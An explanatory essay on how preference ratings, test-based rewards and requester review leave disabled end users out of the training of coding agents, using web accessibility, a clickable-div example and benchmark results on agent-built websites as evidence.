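# Aligning coding agents with end users who never rate their work: the case of accessibility

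## Who uses the software that coding agents write, and who judges it?

A coding agent is a language model that plans, writes, runs and revises code through software tools, with little human inspection of the code. The person who tells it what to build (the requester) may be a professional programmer or someone who has never read HTML, the language of web pages. The people who later use the software are its end users, and most of them never meet the requester or the company that trained the model. Aligning a coding agent usually means making it do what requesters want, but the resulting software may not serve end users. Web accessibility, the practice of building websites that disabled people can use, offers unusually good evidence on whether it does.

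### A "Buy" button, written two ways

Suppose the owner of a small pottery asks a coding agent for a shop page. She opens the page, clicks "Buy", watches a mug land in the basket and publishes the site. A blind customer then visits with a screen reader, a program that turns the page into speech or Braille, and finds the mug, the price and no button. The agent could have written the control in either of these ways:

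```html
<!-- a generic box with a click action attached -->
<div class="buy" onclick="addToBasket()">Buy</div>

<!-- the browser's own button -->
<button type="button" class="buy" onclick="addToBasket()">Buy</button>
```

With the same styling the two look identical, and both respond to a mouse. They differ in the accessibility tree, a description of the page that the browser builds next to the visible one. Each entry in the tree has a role (button, link, heading), an accessible name, which is the text that identifies the element, and states, such as whether the keyboard can reach it. Screen readers and other assistive technology, meaning any software or hardware through which a disabled person uses a computer, take their information from this tree. Murg, in *The Gift You Do NOT Want*, built such a pair and inspected both in the Firefox browser. The native button had the role "button", took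 its name from its text and was focusable, so the Tab key could land on it. The div had the role "generic", no name and no focusable state. For the pottery shop, that works out as follows:

| Way of using the page | Native button | Clickable div |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Works | Works |
| Screen reader, reading through the text | "Buy, button" | "Buy" |
| Tab key | Focus lands on it; Enter or Space presses it | Focus skips it |
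| Speech input | "Click Buy" presses it | No named button for the command to match |

The blind customer may still be able to press the div with a screen reader. Adam (2016) notes in *Building Accessible Buttons with ARIA* that NVDA and JAWS, two screen readers for Windows, trigger the click action when the user presses Enter or Space, and that VoiceOver on an iPhone does so on a double tap. But the customer would first have to guess that a plain word in the middle of a product description is a control. A sighted customer who uses only the keyboard, without a screen reader, cannot press it, because a div's click action fires only for the mouse, as MDN's *ARIA* reference page for web developers explains.

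The pottery example is invented, but web pages that work for some users and not others are common. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that none of 90 agent-built websites was fully accessible, although 80 had a perfect score for function.

### Four parties, and where each one's judgement enters

Besides the requester and the end user, two other parties influenced that button. The developer is the company that trains the language model. Raters compare or score the model's outputs, and the developer trains the model on their judgments.

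Developers first train a model to predict text, including a great deal of public web code, so it starts by learning the habits of earlier programmers. Those habits are poor. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, surveyed a million home pages in 2026 and found an average of 56.1 detected errors per page, up from 51 a year before (*Tolerating Inaccessibility*). Shopping sites averaged 71, according to the trade magazine Retail Focus. The surveyed pages are not a training set, and developers can filter their training data, but a model that learns how people usually write shop pages probably learns from a lot of code like this. Disabled users influence this stage only indirectly, through the programmers who considered their needs.

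*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three kinds of further training that come after that. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests and format its answers. Preference fine-tuning uses preference data, which records which outputs raters preferred. Usually, the developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Lambert calls this stage largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, which fairly describes why a rater might prefer one shop page to another. A rater who looks at two finished pages on a screen cannot tell the div from the button. Disabled end users have no say at this stage unless some of the raters use assistive technology themselves and rate the pages with it.

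The third kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the rater with a program that checks the output. For code, the check is often a set of tests, and the reward (the number that training increases) depends on whether the code passes. Whoever wrote the tests therefore judges the code. The div will pass a test that finds the word "Buy", clicks it and checks the basket, but it will fail one that tries to reach the control with Tab and then presses Enter. Both tests are easy to write, and a blind customer has no say in which one is used.

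The requester's review comes last, and for a small site it may be the only inspection. *CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what such a review catches. In the study, 16 programmers without accessibility training edited the code of two real websites, one with GitHub's Copilot assistant and one without. Every task called for an accessible solution, such as properly labelled form fields, but the instructions did not mention accessibility and the researchers concealed the purpose of the study. Fourteen of the 16 did not know the main accessibility standard. With Copilot, participants failed to ask for accessible code, skipped manual steps such as replacing placeholder descriptions of images, and could not verify whether the code complied. Copilot left more of the work to the programmer than a coding agent does, and nearly all the participants were students, so the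 numbers may not carry over. But the potter, who cannot read code as these participants could, is probably no better at checking it.

The customer judges the page only after all of this. She may write to the shop, or she may buy a mug somewhere else without the owner ever learning that she came. The developer learns at most that the owner accepted the page, and that acceptance can become evidence for the next round of training. The customer is an absent user, meaning an end user whose judgement is not part of the training data, the tests or the requester's review. Absence does not depend on disability, so a sighted customer with an old phone may be an absent user, while a blind requester is not.

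Value-sensitive design, which tries to build human values into technology from the start, has the related idea of an indirect stakeholder. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes indirect stakeholders as the large population that a system can affect without their ever interacting with it. The customer is an indirect stakeholder of the coding agent, though she uses the shop directly. The paper also reports the criticism that such a broad category can obscure marginalised groups, which is a good reason to ask at each step whose judgement is missing.

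*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed more than thirty studies and found that evaluations often did not directly involve disabled users.

### How disabled people operate a page

A sighted mouse user can take in a page at a glance and point, while a screen-reader user moves through it in sequence, using the arrow keys for text and "quick keys" to jump between elements of one kind, such as headings. She can also call up a list of the page's elements, as AudioEye's *Web Accessibility 101* describes for VoiceOver and NVDA. The pottery's div would not appear in a list of buttons. WebAIM (2025) calls headings the primary means by which screen-reader users navigate content, though they can look like decoration to other users. It found no headings on 9.8% of the home pages it surveyed that year.

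Sighted people who cannot use a mouse, for example because of a tremor, press Tab to move between controls and Enter or Space to activate them. They need a visible outline around the current control to know where they are. People with low vision enlarge the text or magnify part of the screen, and they depend on contrast between text and background. WebAIM's 2025 survey found text with too little contrast on 79.1% of home pages. Speech-input users say the name of the control they want. If the label on the screen differs from the accessible name in the code, the words they read out match no control. *Tools and Techniques*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, also lists selection switches for people who can use neither keyboard nor mouse, and adjustments such as captions or a slower pointer.

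These groups do not all face the same obstacles. The div doesn't affect a low-vision customer who uses a mouse, and pale grey text on a white background doesn't affect a blind customer. Whether software is "accessible" therefore always depends on which users and tools are meant.

### ARIA and WCAG

A programmer can keep the div and repair it with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that tell assistive technology what an element is, its name and its state. According to W3C's *Notes on ARIA Use in HTML*, adding a role overrides the element's native role in the accessibility tree, so with `role="button"` on the div, the screen reader announces "Buy, button". The role changes nothing else, so the Tab key still skips the div, and Enter still does nothing for a keyboard user without a screen reader.

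W3C's *Read Me First*, an introduction to ARIA for programmers, calls a role a promise that the author has also supplied the keyboard behaviour, and compares breaking it to a "Place Order" button that empties the shopping cart. To keep that promise, Murg had to add another attribute to make the div focusable, a script for the Enter key and another for Space. The fake button still fires by mistake if someone presses Space on a different control, moves the focus to the fake button and then releases the key. In the shop, this adds a mug to the basket that the user didn't choose. A native button takes one line and provides the focus and keyboard behaviour without this fault.

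W3C's slogan is "No ARIA is better than Bad ARIA", and WebAIM's 2025 survey of home pages gives it some support. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 detected errors, and pages without it averaged 27. WebAIM notes that pages with ARIA are also more complex, so ARIA may not have caused the errors. The comparison still shows that the presence of ARIA is not a sign that a page is accessible, though a person or model skimming the code could easily take it for one.

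The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) define what counts as an error. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, they consist of 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline contains testable success criteria, and each criterion has a level. Level A is the basic requirement for some disabled people to use the content, AA removes significant barriers, and AAA adds improvements for some users. Each level also requires meeting all the criteria of the levels below it. WebAIM's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines* page recommends AA for most websites and says that neither WebAIM's own site nor the WCAG site can claim full AAA. W3C published the current version, 2.2, in October 2023. Newer versions add criteria and leave the old ones almost unchanged, which makes results from different years easier to compare.

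The clickable div fails two criteria, both at level A:

- Criterion 4.1.2, "Name, Role, Value", requires that software can determine the name and role of every control. W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* notes that standard HTML controls already meet it when programmers use them as specified.
- Criterion 2.1.1, "Keyboard", requires that everything work from the keyboard, except what by nature cannot, such as freehand drawing, in the paraphrase of MDN.

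The first failure is familiar enough that W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* has an entry for it, with a test procedure. The tester finds elements with scripted actions and checks whether HTML or ARIA gives each one a role. If neither does, the page fails. The half-repaired div, which has a role but no keyboard behaviour, passes this test. It still fails the keyboard criterion, because a customer without a mouse cannot use it to buy the mug.

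### Why accessibility is a good test case

Disabled users, unlike most absent users, have a testable written standard for what software should provide them. No such standard covers what a shop page should provide for someone who has never bought anything online. The accessibility standard was written long before coding agents existed, and by neither the developer nor the requester, so researchers can use it to judge an agent's output independently of both. Free programs such as axe-core check part of the standard automatically, though WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors is not necessarily accessible. Laws in the United States and the European Union also require many site owners to provide access. These laws matter for alignment because the potter who approved the div may have approved something she would not want if she understood it.

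Accessibility is a favourable case because developers who want to improve a coding agent have written guidelines to train it on and tests to run. Users who are missing from the ratings for other reasons can expect less support. Coverage is uneven even within disability. Aljedaani and Mollik found that the studies they reviewed paid little attention to guidelines for people with cognitive disabilities.

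It is also hard for a requester to stand in for the missing user. She has some idea of how a slow page feels to a customer on a train because she has been on trains, but she gets no hint when an accessibility role is missing. Deliberate testing helps less than one might hope. Murg used to demonstrate such faults to developers with a screen reader, but now prefers the keyboard and the accessibility tree because newcomers found the screen reader overwhelming. Developers who do learn to use one can still reach the wrong conclusion. NVDA and JAWS trigger the click action on fake buttons, so a div seems to respond to Enter and Space while the screen reader is running. Adam advises switching it off and pressing the keys again.

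## Why do preference ratings and tests leave some users out?

A page can get high ratings and do well on automatic tests but still be useless to a customer who uses a screen reader, even when the raters are honest and the tests are correct. Simple arithmetic shows why this happens with ratings.

### How a vote becomes a reward

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each page has a value *v* to the rater, and the chance that the rater picks page A over page B depends only on the difference between the two values:

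```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B)))
```

A page's chance of winning a vote is the logistic function of its lead in value over the other page. Pages of equal value each win half the time, a page with a lead of 1 wins 73% of votes, and a page with a lead of 3 wins 95%.

Suppose two models each build a page for the pottery shop. Page A has better layout and typography, but its "Buy" control is a clickable div that contains a picture of a basket and no text, so a blind customer cannot find out how to buy anything. Page B looks plainer and works with a screen reader. The raters view both pages on a screen and use a mouse. They value A's polish at 0.5 and the missing text at zero, because they never notice it. The formula gives A a 62% chance of winning.

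In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict votes on websites. The model gives each page one number, r. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all votes, where σ is the logistic function above. If 62% of the votes on pages like A and B go to A, this loss is smallest when r_A − r_B equals ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. By the method's standards, the reward model has then recovered the raters' values correctly.

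The next step, reinforcement learning, can turn a mild preference into strong training pressure. Chi and colleagues generate eight pages for each prompt. Each page's training score is its reward minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose four of the pages resemble A, four resemble B, and nothing else differs. If the rewards are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so every A scores +1 and every B scores −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the scores would be the same if only 51% of raters had preferred A. Real pages differ in many ways at once, which dilutes the effect, but the training pressure can still be strong when the vote is nearly even.

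Now add page C, which has A's looks and B's working buttons. The raters value C and A equally, so C wins 50% of the time against A. More votes from the same raters would only estimate that 50% more precisely, and the reward model would have no reason to prefer the page that everyone can use. Training therefore spreads a defect that happens to come with polish, as in A against B, and leaves alone a defect that comes with nothing visible. It can also work against a repair. If raters find pale grey text slightly more elegant than dark text, by 0.1, the version that people with low vision struggle to read wins 52% of the votes. (Raters who use a screen reader would change these numbers, by an amount that depends on how many there are.)

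### What a scripted click finds

Tests depend less on taste than ratings do, but most tests of web pages operate them roughly as a mouse user would. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 219 web-page tasks and VisRL, a training method that rewards a model partly for passing interaction tests. During training, a program finds each page's form fields, buttons and links, plus any other element with a click action or a hand-shaped mouse cursor, and draws a numbered box around each one on a screenshot. A vision model proposes actions from the screenshot, such as typing into field 0 and clicking button 2, and the program carries them out. An action succeeds if the expected text appears or the page changes in another way that the program can detect. The score is the share of actions that succeed.

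This scan would find the potter's div along with any native buttons, and the program can click the div directly through a stored reference to the element. That click counts as a success, so replacing the div with a real button would not change the score.

The agent that grades finished pages in WebUIProof can click, type, scroll and hover, but it has no action for moving between controls with Tab. The agents that Chi and colleagues use to try out websites can press any key, including Tab, but their instructions recommend clicks for buttons, links, menus and checkboxes, and tell them to click a text field before typing in it. A cheaper version acts at random and picks its targets by several signs, including accessibility roles and click handlers. Either sign is enough, so it can still pick an element that has a click handler but no accessibility role.

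In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in favour of such agents that their failure to operate a page partly reveals non-standard or poor design. That could help disabled users if the agent found controls by role and name, as a screen reader does, because it would then fail on the potter's div. An agent that finds the basket icon on a screenshot would not fail there.

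### What current rewards pay for

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a small open model to write multi-page websites. Their standing instructions to the model say that all interactive components must "support keyboard navigation and accessibility (ARIA attributes where needed)", and a later line repeats that accessibility matters. The reward has no part that would detect whether the model complied. It works like this:

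- A site that breaks the required file structure or fails to build gets 0.
- For any other site, a vision-language model looks at screenshots and gives a grade from 0 to 5. The criteria are correct rendering, relevant content, a harmonious layout, and modern, beautiful design.
- The site gets another 0.1 if it runs without errors, and 0.1 if the model put its reasoning in the required format.

The maximum score is 5.2, and 96% of it comes from screenshots. Moving up one visual grade adds ten times as much to the score as running without errors. ARIA attributes don't show in a screenshot, so adding them doesn't raise the score.

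Jiang and colleagues chose this design because sending an agent to explore every site during training takes a lot of resources and gives noisy scores. When they tried other weights, a heavier bonus for error-free running also tended to lower the share of sites that passed interaction tests. Function still improved under the mostly visual reward. The original model passed 1.59% of interaction tests, rising to 20.08% after it imitated 600 example sites and 29.21% after further training with reinforcement learning. The grade can reflect some functional problems because a broken page often looks broken, and the grader also considers whether elements such as search bars seem functional. Accessibility may not improve in the same way, because a missing role or name doesn't change how the page looks.

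They also had three experienced front-end developers rate 101 of the generated sites for functionality and visual appeal, and the ratings correlated with the reward at 0.76. This is decent evidence that the reward measures what those developers were judging, but the comparison could not have revealed a quality that both the ratings and the reward left out.

VisRL gives tests more weight. Its reward puts a weight of 0.6 on the look of a screenshot, 0.3 on interaction tests and 0.1 on a simple analysis of the code. The visual score is also meant to reflect interactivity, and up to two of its five points depend on how many buttons, forms, tabs and charts appear in the screenshot, whether or not they work. Tsai and colleagues also trained models on each part of the reward alone. The model trained on looks made attractive pages that worked poorly, and the one trained on tests made plain pages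 that worked. Shifting weight from looks to tests raised the share of pages that passed every test from about 28% to about 37%. The weights therefore affect what the model learns, and a quality with no weight improves only by chance or because it is linked to something the reward measures. Neither the VisRL nor the WebGen-R1 paper reports accessibility, so whether it rose or fell during training is unknown.

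Sometimes a judge detects an accessibility problem but deducts few points for it. In Xiao and colleagues' worked example of their reward, GPT-5 grades a screenshot of a pizza restaurant's site. It lists low-contrast text among "minor design flaws" and awards 93 points out of 100, including 28 of the 30 for aesthetics and readability. The low contrast may make the menu unreadable for a customer with low vision.

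Chi and colleagues go further, with a reward model whose only input is a recording of a person or program using the site. It predicts votes almost as well as a model given all the code (69.0% against 69.7%). They then trained a website generator with a recording-only reward model, using random clicks in place of a user. The trained model beat the original more often, by 6.7 percentage points, and its sites failed to build less often than those of a model trained with a code-only reward. This is probably progress for ordinary visitors. But a recording of mouse clicks looks the same whether the site uses a div or a button, so this reward model could not score the button higher even if raters cared about it.

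### Who votes on agent-built websites

The largest public set of such votes is Arena Webdev Preferences, which Chi and colleagues drew from Code Arena, a website that ranks coding models. The set contains 6,858 comparisons from July 2026. A visitor describes a site, two anonymous models each build it, and the visitor tries both versions and votes. The voter is the person who requested the site, and the site may never have another user. The median voter spent 188 seconds with the sites before choosing.

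Chi and colleagues kept a comparison only if both sites used the React framework and built successfully, the two versions differed by more than 5% of their characters, and the voter spent between one and ten minutes on them. They dropped ties, and votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few neighbouring countries. They did not filter by how the voter operated the page. These filters are sensible for predicting preferences, but some of them can remove evidence about accessibility. If two pages look alike and only one has proper buttons, a sighted voter will probably call a tie, and the comparison will be dropped. Changing a few divs into buttons may also alter less than 5% of the characters. The ten-minute limit could exclude someone who works through two unfamiliar pages with a screen reader.

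Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, ran a similar platform for code in ten programming languages. They ranked ten models with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one value per model instead of one per page. They found voters through open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteer experts. Voters could also judge qualities such as correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design separately. The paper does not list accessibility among these qualities, although it would have been easy to add.

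These votes are also noisy. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts rejudge 100 comparisons from an older Arena dataset. The experts' verdicts matched the original votes 53% of the time, or 77.4% with ties left out. The two experts agreed with each other only 65% of the time, ties included. When they had a written checklist for each request, covering its intention, static quality and behaviour in use, agreement rose to about 90%. A checklist can therefore make judges much more consistent, but if it leaves out keyboard use, they can agree perfectly without checking whether the keyboard works.

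Li and colleagues then tested LLM judges, language models that grade other models' output, against the experts' labels on 654 comparisons. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the labels 70% of the time, while human judges agreed 85% of the time. The LLM judges date from 2025, but the reward models that Chi and colleagues trained in 2026 also reach about 70% on different data. GPT-4.1 relied mainly on code. Its agreement barely changed when it had only the code, but fell to 61% when it had only screenshots. A missing role or name shows up in the code, so an LLM judge could catch problems that a human rater cannot see. But researchers grade these judges by their agreement with people. In the pottery example, a judge that always chose the usable page B would contradict 62% of the votes and score poorly.

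Raters can also overlook failures that a few clicks would reveal. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *WebCraftBench*, had 17 models build 369 applications each and scored the results separately for looks, usability and fit with the request. Usability meant how well the application worked for an AI agent that explored it as a software tester would. The correlation between looks and usability is 0.85 when scores are averaged by model, but only 0.36 across individual applications, so people can tell little from an application's looks about how well it works. GPT-5.6-Sol ranks first for looks but sixth for usability.

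The combined score agreed with human votes on 168 of 197 pairs. It disagreed on one of the 50 pairs with the clearest difference in score. In that pair, a rater preferred a polished page whose game crashed soon after starting over a sparser page with a working Sudoku. Liu and colleagues had extra annotators review and correct the votes, but this preference stood. This is a single case, and the vote does not show the rater's reasons. Still, a sighted mouse user would discover a crash much more easily than an unnamed button. WebCraftBench would catch the crash but might miss the button, because its usability judge treats a path the agent never tried as neither a strength nor a weakness.

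### Do votes track accessibility?

No published study seems to have checked whether people comparing two web pages tend to vote for the more accessible one, though one may exist. Such a study could use public data, since Chi and colleagues have released 6,390 of their comparisons, each with the prompt, both websites and the vote.

A researcher could rebuild both sites in each pair and run an automated accessibility checker such as axe-core on them. A script could then try to reach every clickable element with Tab and press it with Enter. The researcher could then fit the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for the differences in accessibility, visual quality and length. An accessibility coefficient near zero would mean that voters are indifferent to accessibility, and a negative one would mean that they favor less accessible sites.

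Voting data could disprove this argument. If it is right, missing accessible names, wrong roles and keyboard traps should have no effect on votes once the analysis controls for appearance. Defects that sighted voters can see, such as poor contrast, may move votes in either direction. If pages with correct names and roles still won more often, the most likely reason would be that stronger models write pages that are both better looking and more accessible. To rule that out, the researcher would need to compare pages by the same two models.

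The sample is large enough to be useful. If all 6,390 pairs differed in accessibility, the margin of error on the winning share would be a little over one percentage point, so even a 52 to 48 split would be distinguishable from an even one. The filters limit what the result would cover, and checkers find only some of the barriers. A cleaner experiment would take one page, change only the div, and ask people to vote on the two versions, with ties allowed. It would probably produce many ties.

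### Three explanations for inaccessible pages

An agent that writes the div may have learned to do so from human code. Raters may have failed to discourage the habit, or encouraged it by accident. Or the agent may be able to write an accessible page but not do so because the request never mentioned accessibility. Many requests are short and leave little room for such details. Those in WebCraftBench, which come from real use, have a median length of 105 characters, and annotators considered 63% of them less than fully clear.

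The remedies differ, so it is worth knowing which explanation carries the most weight. Each predicts something different:

| Main cause | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible training code | The same model before and after preference training | Errors about as common before as after |
| Raters' preferences | The same two versions of the model | Errors become more common as pages become more attractive |
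| Silent requests | The same model with and without a request for accessibility | Most errors disappear when the request mentions it |

The explanations can all be true at once. Raters choose among pages the model already writes, so they cannot introduce a div it would never write. If raters were purely indifferent, as between pages A and C, the error rate would stay where the training code had put it, and a researcher could not tell from the first comparison alone whether raters were indifferent or absent. To separate these possibilities, the researcher could use the reward model to score two versions of a page that differ only in the button and see whether the score changes.

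WebGen-R1 is a convenient place to start because Jiang and colleagues released their code and data and compared four versions of one model: the original, one trained to imitate example sites, one trained with reinforcement learning only, and one trained with both. Each version could build the same sites twice, once with the lines about accessibility in its instructions and once without. If the lines make no difference to any version, requests that don't mention accessibility are a poor explanation for this model's errors, though a larger model might follow the same lines better. If errors jump after the imitation stage, the cause is the example sites, which came from GPT-4.1. If errors rise during reinforcement learning, the likely cause is the visual reward, which stands in for raters by imitating their taste.

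The comparison would be fairer if it used errors per control on pages that render, rather than errors per site. Only 31% of the original model's sites render, against 96% for the fully trained version, and more elaborate pages contain more controls to get wrong.

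## How accessible are the websites that coding agents build by default?

To help weigh those explanations, Huq and colleagues measured how accessible agents' websites are when nobody mentions accessibility. They tested coding agents and models that people were using in 2026. Studies from 2024 had already found accessibility faults in websites that developers wrote with ChatGPT's help, but most earlier research looked at code snippets or static pages.

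### Ninety websites from three requests

The three requests were for a course catalogue with a syllabus and documents, a meal planner with recipes and a shopping list, and a travel journal with charts of trip expenses. Huq and colleagues based their choice on 748 GitHub websites that showed traces of AI help, such as commits signed by Claude, and on site ideas that eight experts had agreed on in an earlier study. They also looked for page elements that often cause accessibility problems and that automated checkers can test. The sites therefore resemble what people build with agents, but they probably contain more forms, tables and charts than a potter's online shop would.

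The requests were 225 to 680 words long, far longer than most real ones. They described features, such as a panel for viewing course materials, without prescribing how to code them, and they did not ask for accessibility. Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) built the sites using four language models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max). For each request, Huq and colleagues paired every agent with every model, varied how much reasoning the models did, and repeated some combinations to see how much chance affected the results. This produced 30 sites per request.

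Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote a script for each site that used the site as a visitor would. On the meal planner, for example, the script created a recipe, added it to the week's plan and ticked items off the shopping list. Each script saved snapshots of the page at set points, and three automated checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access checker and QualWeb) examined every snapshot. A scan of the opening page alone would miss a faulty form that appears only after a click.

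The same scripts tested whether the sites worked, and the average site passed 97.83% of these functional tests. Two software engineering students repeated the tests by hand on nine sites, and a third person settled their disagreements. The final results matched the automated ones in 126 of 129 cases.

### How the accessibility score works

Huq and colleagues merged the three checkers' findings for each site and turned them into a score from 0 to 100:

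```
score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

VP = interface elements with a detected violation / all interface elements
CB = WCAG criteria violated at least once / WCAG criteria the checkers cover
```

Violation prevalence (VP) is the share of elements with at least one violation. A single bad colour can raise VP by affecting hundreds of elements, so the formula averages it with criterion breadth (CB), which measures how many kinds of violation occur. CB treats a criterion that fails once the same as one that fails 200 times.

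The published averages imply that the checkers cover about 40 criteria. Each additional kind of violation therefore lowers a site's score by about 1.25 points, and each additional percentage point of faulty elements lowers it by half a point. The score doesn't depend on whether a fault is a nuisance or stops someone from using the site.

### What the checkers found

All 90 sites had accessibility violations. The mean accessibility score was 88.33, and sites ranged from 73.87 to 97.24. On average, a site had 80.43 elements with a violation and broke 3.61 criteria. The meal planners did worst, with an average of 145 such elements, and the travel journals did best, with 35. Scores for function and accessibility were unrelated.

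These were the eight most common failures:

| WCAG criterion | What it requires | Sites that failed (of 90) | Average faulty elements on those sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (Minimum) | Text stands out enough from its background | 90 | 62.7 |
| Name, Role, Value | Software can identify each control and its state | 58 | 14.9 |
| Info and Relationships | The code contains the structure that the layout shows | 37 | 5.4 |
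| Label in Name | The accessible name includes the visible label | 36 | 8.7 |
| Language of Page | The code specifies the page's language | 29 | 1.0 |
| Keyboard | Everything works without a mouse | 22 | 1.3 |
| Non-text Content | Images and charts have a text alternative | 21 | 7.0 |
| Target Size (Minimum) | Controls are large enough or far enough apart | 13 | 10.0 |

More than three quarters of the faulty elements had low contrast. The same colours recurred in dates, secondary labels, tables and buttons, which suggests that a few shared colour settings caused many of these faults. If so, changing one line of code could fix dozens of elements.

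Low contrast is also the failure a sighted requester is most likely to notice, so the lack of ratings from end users can't fully explain it. Raters' taste or habits in human-written code may also contribute.

The other failures depended more on what the agent was building. Form fields and menus lacked reliable names or labels on 27 of the 30 meal planners. Charts on 25 of the travel journals had faults such as missing names or unsuitable ARIA roles. Eighteen catalogues had scrolling areas that a keyboard user could not operate. Missing language declarations affected 29 catalogues and no other sites, probably because of something about that project, perhaps its embedded documents.

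Some faults look like failed attempts to help. One catalogue had a button that displayed the site's title, "EpochHistory, in context", but its accessible name was "Go to course catalog". That name may be more useful to a blind visitor because it explains what the button does, but people who use speech input may be unable to activate the button by saying the text they see.

Three blind testers also ran into problems on each of the three default sites they tried.

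### The model mattered more than the agent or the effort

With reasoning effort set to high, Sonnet 5's sites had a mean score of 92.85, DeepSeek's 90.20, Qwen's 89.19 and GPT-5.6-Sol's 84.77. The differences between models were statistically significant (p = 0.013), though each mean comes from only nine sites. The three agents' mean scores were within about one point of each other.

More reasoning made little difference: the mean score rose from 88.06 at low effort to 89.47 at high effort, which was not significant. The paper reports the same p-value, 0.823, for agent and effort, so one of the two may be a copying error. Either way, the gap is small compared with chance variation. When the same agent and model built the same site three times with the same settings, the best and worst scores differed by 6.6 points on average, so a requester who tries two models once each could easily pick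 the worse one.

### Agents thought about accessibility but did not check it

Readable summaries of the models' reasoning were available for 81 of the 90 runs, and the summaries for 39 of those runs mentioned accessibility at least once. The mentions were mostly about accessible names and ARIA, page structure, text alternatives, keyboard access and visible focus. Those 39 runs had a mean score of 89.73, compared with 88.61 for all 81.

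The agents took about 79 actions per site, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, and 38 of those verified the work. But in the 90 runs, they never ran an accessibility checker, measured the contrast or did anything else that specifically tested accessibility. Sites that the agents verified more tended to score somewhat higher, but this correlation doesn't show that the extra verification improved them.

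This gives some support to the idea that requests that don't mention accessibility are part of the problem. The models knew enough about accessibility to bring it up unprompted in almost half of the readable runs, but the agents did not treat it as something to check before finishing. The reasoning summaries are incomplete, so some models may have considered accessibility more often than the counts suggest.

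### Two other tests of default behaviour

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility") covers eight models and 32 tasks, from a group of checkboxes to a shopping home page. Each model did each task five times without accessibility instructions, which produced 1,280 samples. A sample passed only if axe-core found no WCAG violations and the code met the requirements people had written for that task. Twelve per cent passed. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, at 25%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 3%. None of the shopping home pages built with React in a dark style passed.

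The task-specific requirements revealed faults that would affect only some users. In one version of the checkbox task, the Space key worked in 36 of 40 samples, but 28 had no accessible label for the group and 36 did not connect the help text to the checkboxes. A sighted keyboard user could fill in most of these forms without trouble, but a screen-reader user might hear "Email, checkbox" without learning what question it answers.

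The ranking of models also depends on which faults are counted. Claude Opus 4.7 had the fewest failures on the task-specific requirements, at 0.96 per sample, but averaged 3.56 axe-core failures, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.4. Across all models, contrast made up 89% of the axe-core failures in Microsoft's breakdown by rule. If Opus's axe-core failures are also mostly about contrast, its pages might work better than GPT-5.4's for blind visitors but worse for visitors with low vision.

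*AIMAC*, a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation, which campaigns for digital accessibility, covers more models but tests each one less thoroughly. As of January 2026, it had 37 models build one page in each of 28 categories, without accessibility guidance, and ran axe-core on the results. Its measure is a "debt", where lower is better. A critical fault, such as a button without a name, costs 5 points, and a serious one, such as low contrast, costs 2. Repeats of the same fault add less and less:

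```
cost of one kind of fault = base × (1 + k × log2(N))

N = number of times the fault occurs on the page
base = 5 if critical, 2 if serious
k = 0.75 if critical, 0.5 if serious, 0.33 for colour contrast
```

A model's result is its median debt over the 28 pages. GPT-5.2 Pro did best, with 2.77, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worst, with 10.65. GPT-5.2 Codex came second with 3.05, which is the debt of a page with three low-contrast elements and no other critical or serious fault. So for the best models, the typical page has few faults that axe-core can detect.

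AIMAC's results for successive models give mixed evidence on whether training models to make more attractive pages makes those pages less accessible. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worse than the Gemini 2.5 model in the benchmark, as one would expect if training on raters' preferences reduced accessibility. But GPT-5.2 Codex improved on its predecessor, from 3.53 to 3.05. The models also differ in many ways besides their training on ratings.

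The three tests rank developers' models differently. OpenAI's models took the top three places in both Microsoft's test and AIMAC, but in Huq and colleagues' study a Claude model came first and GPT-5.6-Sol came last. The tests used different model versions, tasks and scoring rules, so none of the rankings is a reliable guide to how the next release will perform.

According to KESQ's *Study* (2026), AudioEye asked five AI coding tools to build a news site, a shop and a financial services site that met WCAG. The study's headline finding is that AI coding tools do not write accessible code, but it tests whether they can follow an accessibility instruction, not what they build by default. AudioEye also sells accessibility products, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

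### How a score of 88 and a pass rate of 12% can describe similar pages

Huq and colleagues' mean score of 88 can't be compared directly with Microsoft's pass rate of 12%. The score mostly reflects how much of a site is faulty, while the pass rate is the share of samples in which the tests found nothing wrong. The 90 sites that averaged 88 would have a pass rate of zero by Microsoft's standard.

Suppose a page has 20 parts, each with an independent 10% chance of a fault. On average, 90% of the parts are fine, but the chance that all 20 are fine is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Real faults are not independent, since one bad colour choice can affect many parts, but the gap between the share of parts that are fine and the share of pages with no faults arises in much the same way.

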